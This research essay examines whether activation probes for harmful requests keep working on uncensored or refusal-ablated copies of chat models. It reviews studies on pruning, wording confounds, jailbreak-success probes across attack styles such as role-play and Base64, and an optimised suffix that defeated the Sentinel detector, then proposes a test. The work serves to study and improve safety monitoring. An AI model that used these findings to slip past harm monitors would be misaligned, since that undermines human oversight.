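The effect of pruning partly survived fine-tuning on harmless data, which tends to weaken a chat model's refusals. After one round of training on Dolly, a public set of ordinary instructions, the unpruned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.300 for harmfulness and the pruned one 0.036. The gap was smaller in Qwen2.5-14B (0.204 against 0.083) and smaller still in Qwen2.5-32B (0.224 against 0.153). Training on 30 harmful examples largely restored the ability to write harmful answers, so the pruning had left much of the underlying knowledge in place.

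Orgad and colleagues tested recognition by asking each model whether a request was harmful, and also asked it to explain the harm. Pruned models could still do both about as well as before pruning. The weights that supported recognising, explaining, refusing and answering hardly overlapped. Some pruned models refused even to discuss harmful requests, so the researchers had to write the opening words of their replies to see whether the ability was still there.

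This is indirect but encouraging evidence for detectors. A model that correctly says a request is harmful must have that information somewhere in its activations, so a refitted probe should find it. We can't tell from the answers whether an old probe would find it, or whether an old threshold would still work. Another limitation is that Orgad and colleagues asked about requests, and a model might classify a request correctly without tracking harm through its own long answer.

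The alteration was also the reverse of uncensoring. The researchers removed the model's ability to produce harmful answers and found that it could still recognize them, whereas uncensoring makes a model produce more of them. If the two abilities use different weights, it should be possible to change either one alone. But someone who uncensors a model by fine-tuning all of its weights has no particular reason to leave recognition unchanged.

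The separation between abilities may also depend on the parent model. In chat models, Orgad and colleagues could remove harmful answers with little loss of factual knowledge, but in pretrained models the two tended to decline together. In OLMo 3, whose developers published checkpoints from each stage of training, a separation that went beyond refusal first appeared with preference training. Orgad and colleagues compared harmful answers with factual knowledge, not with recognition of harm, but their results are still a reason for caution about Dolphin, whose parent is a pretrained Llama.

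Another of their experiments suggests that Weckauff and colleagues' results may not fully apply to uncensored models. When they pruned a different small set of weights before narrow fine-tuning, emergent misalignment fell, often even when the weights were identified on one subject and the model was fine-tuned on another. This agrees with the finding that probes transfer between models tuned on different subjects. Pruning the weights for harmful answers to harmful requests did not have the same effect. The two kinds of harmful behaviour seem to rely on partly different weights, so a probe that transfers among misaligned models may not transfer to a model that has only been changed to stop refusing.

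### Longer answers

Zhang and colleagues report that, in the open-weight models they examined, the hidden states of harmful and harmless text became harder to tell apart as a harmful answer grew longer. This could affect any of these probes. They attribute the problem to pretraining and say ordinary safety training doesn't correct it, perhaps because few training examples start harmfully and then turn safe.

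They support this partly by measuring how well two Llama chat models and a pretrained one predict each token of a harmful answer to a harmful question. The measure is log-perplexity, which is −log p when the model gave the token probability p. The first token had the highest log-perplexity, and the values dropped sharply after it. From the second token to the eighth, log-perplexity was about the same for Llama-3-8B-Instruct as for the pretrained Llama 3, and sometimes lower, so its safety training acted mostly on the first word or two.

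Perplexity is weak evidence about detection, though, because it measures whether the model would continue the answer, and a model can do that while clearly representing the answer as harmful. The finding about hidden states is more relevant because it concerns what a chat model's own states contain, which is what refitting a probe tests. That finding involves neither an uncensored copy nor a transferred probe.

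A detector that combines many tokens can do well even if most of them carry a weak signal, so a weak signal in most tokens is compatible with the AUCs of 0.85 and above for the ablated Llama's answers. Suppose the scores of single tokens all have the same spread, and any two tokens in an answer have a correlation of ρ. The average of n scores then has a spread of √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n) times that of one token. In an invented example, the separation is 2 for each of the first 10 tokens and 1 for each of the next 90, and ρ = 0.3. The average separation per token is 1.1 and the spread shrinks to 0.55, so the averaged score has a separation of about 2.0 and an AUC of 0.92. The last token alone would have an AUC of only 0.76.

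Weckauff and colleagues averaged over the whole answer, which could hide a decline of this kind. Separate AUCs for the start, middle and end of the answers would reveal it. The decline would matter more for an uncensored model than for its parent, which usually refuses and stops within a sentence or two. The uncensored model may write several hundred tokens of instructions, and a detector that judged each token separately would have a weaker signal for most of them. A host could instead keep a running average of the scores from the start of the answer, which would include the early tokens and still let the host stop the model before it completes the instructions.

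## Whether detectors read harm or wording

In most of the tests on altered models, a probe could still rank harmful prompts or answers above harmless ones. But harmful text usually contains different words from harmless text, so a probe that had learned only the words could pass many of these tests. Passing those tests therefore doesn't establish that the models kept their representation of harm.

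### The argument from wording

The argument has four steps:

1. In common test sets, harmful and harmless prompts differ in vocabulary and phrasing, so a probe can separate them without detecting harm.
2. A language model has to represent the words of a request in order to answer it, whether or not it would refuse.
3. Uncensoring changes whether the model answers, and leaves most of its representation of words alone.
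4. A probe that reads wording will therefore rank prompts about as well on the uncensored copy as on the parent.

If all this is true, a probe can transfer successfully even to a copy that has lost its concept of harm. Let T stand for successful transfer, H for a probe that reads harm and W for one that reads wording. Observing T multiplies the odds of H against W by

P(T | H) / P(T | W).

When transfer is nearly certain in both cases, this ratio is close to 1, and the observation is hardly evidence for either.

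An uncensored model almost certainly still represents words, since it can't explain how to make a drug without registering which drug the user named. But a probe trained on the original model also needs that information to be in the same place as before. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove that if two models give identical output scores for every input, then under certain technical conditions an invertible linear map, sometimes with a constant shift, turns one model's final-layer activations into the other's. Every linear probe on the first model then has an exact counterpart on the second, but the counterpart may have quite different weights, so a probe trained on one model may not work on the other even if the two behave identically.

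A wording probe would transfer to an uncensored copy mainly because the copy started from the parent's weights and still uses similar coordinates. There is less reason to expect such a probe to transfer from Meta's official chat model to Dolphin, because the two share only a pretrained ancestor. Even if the probe transfers, its old threshold may not, because uncensoring can shift a wording probe's scores as easily as any other probe's.

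A probe that reads only wording has little advantage over a text classifier, which doesn't depend on the monitored model. The probe will also miss harmful requests in unfamiliar wording, on both the parent model and the uncensored copy.

### What word counts can do

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested whether probes read wording. They trained probes on the last token's final-layer activation in Gemma, Llama and Qwen chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The harmful prompts came from seven public sets, including AdvBench and HarmBench, and the harmless ones from two sets of everyday instructions (Alpaca and Dolly) and two of factual questions. When the training and test prompts came from the same sets, the probes were over 98% accurate. A naive Bayes classifier that only counted words and short word sequences scored 84 to 100%, usually above 95%.

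Wang and colleagues also changed the prompts, because similar scores alone don't prove that the probes used the words. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful content with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length, so a request to make a bomb became a request to make bread. Probes trained on the originals flagged 63 to 92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o rephrased some of the harmless prompts so that they no longer followed the original sentence patterns, the probes flagged at most about 17% of them. The probes also flagged 40 to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts, many of which contain alarming words.

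The rephrasing may have corrected odd English as well as removing the sentence patterns. The instructions to GPT-4o called for replacements that resembled the original words and included the example "lauder clothes" for "launder money", so some of the altered prompts were probably oddly worded. Even so, the probes clearly responded to something other than harm.

The probes' training data can explain this. The harmful requests came from one source and the harmless tasks from another, and no harmless request was phrased like a harmful one, so the probes could have used any difference between the sources to separate the two groups. The experiment therefore shows a fault in the probes but leaves open whether the activations also contain a signal for harm. Wang and colleagues believe that the models understand harm, because the models classified 96.5 to 100% of prompts correctly when asked directly.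 That check used the original prompts, whose wording often reveals the answer, so the bomb-to-bread versions would have been a better test.

The probes did much worse on new datasets. Wang and colleagues trained them on Alpaca and one of two sets of harmful questions, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The probes then caught at most 31% of HarmBench and 43% of AdvBench, and in some models almost none. Wang and colleagues report results at a fixed threshold and give no AUC, so a displaced threshold could explain part of the loss, but not all of it. In nine of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a smaller share of HarmBench's harmful prompts than of Dolly's harmless ones. If harmful prompts had generally scored higher, the probe would have flagged a larger share of them at any threshold.

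Six of those nine cases involved ForbiddenQuestions. A probe trained to separate harmful questions from harmless instructions may learn to detect question phrasing instead of harm. It would then miss the harmful instructions in HarmBench and AdvBench.

Two further results support the view that signals tied to wording survive uncensoring. Probes on the first layer, where the model has done little processing, were already 94 to 98% accurate on familiar prompts. Safety training also made little difference. With BeaverTailsEval as the harmful training set, probes fitted to three pretrained models caught 33 to 47% of AdvBench prompts, and probes fitted to their chat versions caught 34 to 43%. The signals these probes read were present before the models learned to refuse, so an alteration that removes refusal is unlikely to remove them. But Wang and colleagues fitted a new probe to each model and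 did not test any uncensored models.

Other probes do read more than word counts. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) compared its probe with a word-statistics classifier trained on the same kind of synthetic data, and the classifier did significantly worse on the evaluation datasets. Those probes detect high stakes rather than harm. Tsatsos did test probes for detecting harm. On XSTest, their AUC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than that of a classifier given only the prompt text, but on OR-Bench the smallest margin was just 0.03.

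Looking at which tokens raise a probe's score doesn't show whether the probe detects harm or wording. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025), a probe for employment scams gave high scores to manipulative phrases and scam-related keywords. Both a keyword detector and a harm detector would do this, because those words express the harm.

### Predicting whether a jailbreak will work

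Jailbreaks change the wording of a request much more than ordinary rephrasing does. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) put 300 harmful requests into 35 styles of attack, including role-plays, Base64 encoding and fake earlier conversations. They ran the resulting 10,800 prompts, which included the plain versions, on five chat models and used an automated grader to decide whether each answer was harmful. Then they trained probes on the models' activations at the prompt's final token to predict which attempts would succeed.

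Kirch and colleagues found that linear probes that averaged activations over all layers were 77 to 89% accurate on attack styles that appeared in training. When they left one style out of training and tested on it, the average accuracy of linear and nonlinear probes was only 41 to 64% on four of the models. They conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt.

Accuracy is a poor measure here because some attacks rarely work. On Llama-3.2-3B, the best attack succeeded only about 14% of the time. If the test on an unseen attack included all 300 requests, as the sample sizes suggest, a rule that always predicted failure would have been right at least 86% of the time. The probes averaged 55 to 64% accuracy on that model. They were trained on data in which half the attempts succeeded, so they may have predicted success too often while still ranking the prompts fairly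 well by likelihood of success.

More importantly, predicting whether a jailbreak will succeed is a different task from recognising harm. All 10,800 prompts are harmful, so a harm detector should flag every one. A success probe predicts which prompts the model will answer, and uncensoring changes which ones it answers. As an invented example, suppose a parent model answers 10 of 100 harmful requests, and its uncensored copy answers those 10 and 85 more. If the activations stayed the same, a probe that predicted the parent's behaviour perfectly would still flag only the original 10 on the copy and miss the other 85.

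The poor results on unseen attacks imply that a detector needs testing on attack styles absent from its training data, but not that a harm detector would fail on an uncensored model.

One of the five models, Ministral-8B, had no explicit safety training, so it resembles an uncensored model more than the others do. It gave harmful answers to 36% of all attempts, compared with 5 to 12% for the other four. Probes were also more accurate on unseen attacks against Ministral, averaging 74 to 79%, possibly because refusal explains less of why attacks on it fail. Base64 attacks were among the least successful, perhaps because the model couldn't decode them. A probe that predicts whether attacks on such a model will succeed may partly detect whether the model can understand the prompt.

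The success probes found something that influences behaviour. When Kirch and colleagues changed the activations so that a nonlinear probe would predict success, average compliance with plain harmful requests rose from 21% to 41%. The opposite change lowered it to about 5%. A probe that had only learned a list of suspicious words would probably not have allowed this much control. Earlier steering experiments provide similar evidence for the harmfulness direction behind Latent Guard.

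### Sentinel

The results for a detector called Sentinel look much more favourable. *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (Liu, He and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) reports up to 99% accuracy before the model writes anything, and over 94% under attack. Sentinel combines the last token's activations from several layers and passes them to a small neural network. Using several layers helps because an attack that hides a request at one layer may leave it visible at another. The study lists seven open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, none of them uncensored, and gives detailed detection results for six.

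Liu and colleagues trained Sentinel on 1,000 captions of explicit images and 1,000 pleasant descriptions of home life written by a language model. They say the harmless sentences match the captions in structure, which should make wording less useful for telling the two classes apart. But their instructions to the model specified only short sentences about warmth, comfort or happiness at home. The two classes differ in subject and tone as well as harm.

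On three sets of disguised or explicit prompts, Sentinel's accuracy ranged from 88.0 to 99.5%, and it flagged no harmless examples. In one of these sets, SneakyPrompt, innocent words replace sensitive ones, so a simple keyword detector should have missed many of the prompts. Sentinel caught at least 83% of the prompts in that set.

Results on a fourth set, Labelled, suggest that Sentinel may simply have learned to recognise cheerful sentences about home life and to flag whatever looks different. Labelled contains tweets and other mixed text, and Sentinel's accuracy on it was about 84%. The published precision and recall imply that about 84% of the texts were harmful, so flagging everything would have given the same accuracy. They also imply that Sentinel flagged between 91% and nearly 100% of the harmless texts, depending on the model. Flagging whatever looks different would also explain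 why a detector trained on explicit captions caught 91% of jailbreak prompts.

A test on longer conversations is harder to explain this way. Without further training, Sentinel was 97.0% accurate at telling harmful conversations from harmless ones, even though ordinary conversations don't look like descriptions of home life either. Separate error rates for harmful and harmless conversations would show how strong this evidence is.

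Liu and colleagues compared Sentinel with two text-only detectors. Over the first four sets, Llama Guard 3 averaged 58% accuracy and a classifier for explicit text averaged 82%, against 91 to 94% for Sentinel. However, both were existing classifiers with their own training data, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of reading activations from the effect of the training examples. Separating them would require a word-counting classifier trained on the same 2,000 sentences as Sentinel. On Labelled, the explicit-text classifier ranked the texts better than Sentinel did for at least five of the six models.

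Sentinel's signal also appeared very early in Qwen3-4B, where probes did poorly on the initial embeddings but separated the classes well after a single layer. Wording is available that early, but a judgement about harm probably needs more processing. Liu and colleagues caution that separable activations don't mean the model understands malicious intent.

The claim of 94% accuracy under attack also needs qualifying. An attacker who knew Sentinel's weights optimised a string of text to add to each prompt. This defeated a one-layer version of the detector every time, after an average of 13 optimisation steps, and defeated the full detector in up to 58% of attacks.

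### A test on a parent and its uncensored copy

A test could distinguish harm from wording if wording barely helped to predict which prompts were harmful. Each harmful request needs a harmless partner with the same alarming words, similar length and the same final punctuation, as in XSTest. The experimenter should put both partners into the same jailbreak styles, because if only the harmful requests used role-play, a probe could pass by recognising role-play. The experimenter should also keep some whole groups of related requests and some whole families of attack out of the training data, so that the probe can't rely on familiar phrases.

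A text-only classifier trained on the same prompts would measure how much the wording still reveals. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) uses a suitable rule, treating a probe as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it beats the strongest baseline. Its baselines include word counts and simple features such as length, digits and a final question mark. The margin can be small. In *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies a model's decision whether to intervene, probes beat a text classifier only modestly before the model had reasoned about the case.

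The baseline has to be simple because a powerful text classifier such as Llama Guard can also detect harm from a request's text alone. A probe that only matched Llama Guard might therefore still be detecting harm.

The experimenter would then compare the text classifier with the parent's probe run on the parent, the same probe run on the copy, and a refitted probe run on the copy. This table uses invented AUCs to show how to read the results.

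| Text-only classifier | Parent's probe on parent | Parent's probe on copy | Refitted probe on copy | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.90 | The copy kept the signal, and the old probe still reads it |
| 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.89 | The copy kept the signal, but in a different direction |
| 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.67 | The copy lost the signal at this layer, and mostly wording remains |
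| 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.67 | The probe read little more than wording from the start |

Ordinary test sets can't show whether a detector reads harm or wording. Word counts alone separate AdvBench from Alpaca, the main sources in Llorente-Saguer's transfer test, so a probe could lose every signal except wording and still score almost perfectly there.

The test also needs probes for something unrelated to harm, such as whether the request concerns software. If those probes lose as much accuracy on the altered copy as the harm probe does, the alteration has probably disturbed the activations in general. If only the harm probe loses accuracy, the alteration has probably affected the activations related to harm in particular.

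Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would be a convenient parent model because mlabonne's ablated copy and the fine-tuned DarkIdol both descend from it. With 500 prompts in each class, an AUC of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.01, small enough to distinguish the rows of the table. The experimenter should also apply the parent's threshold to each copy and count missed harmful prompts and false alarms separately.
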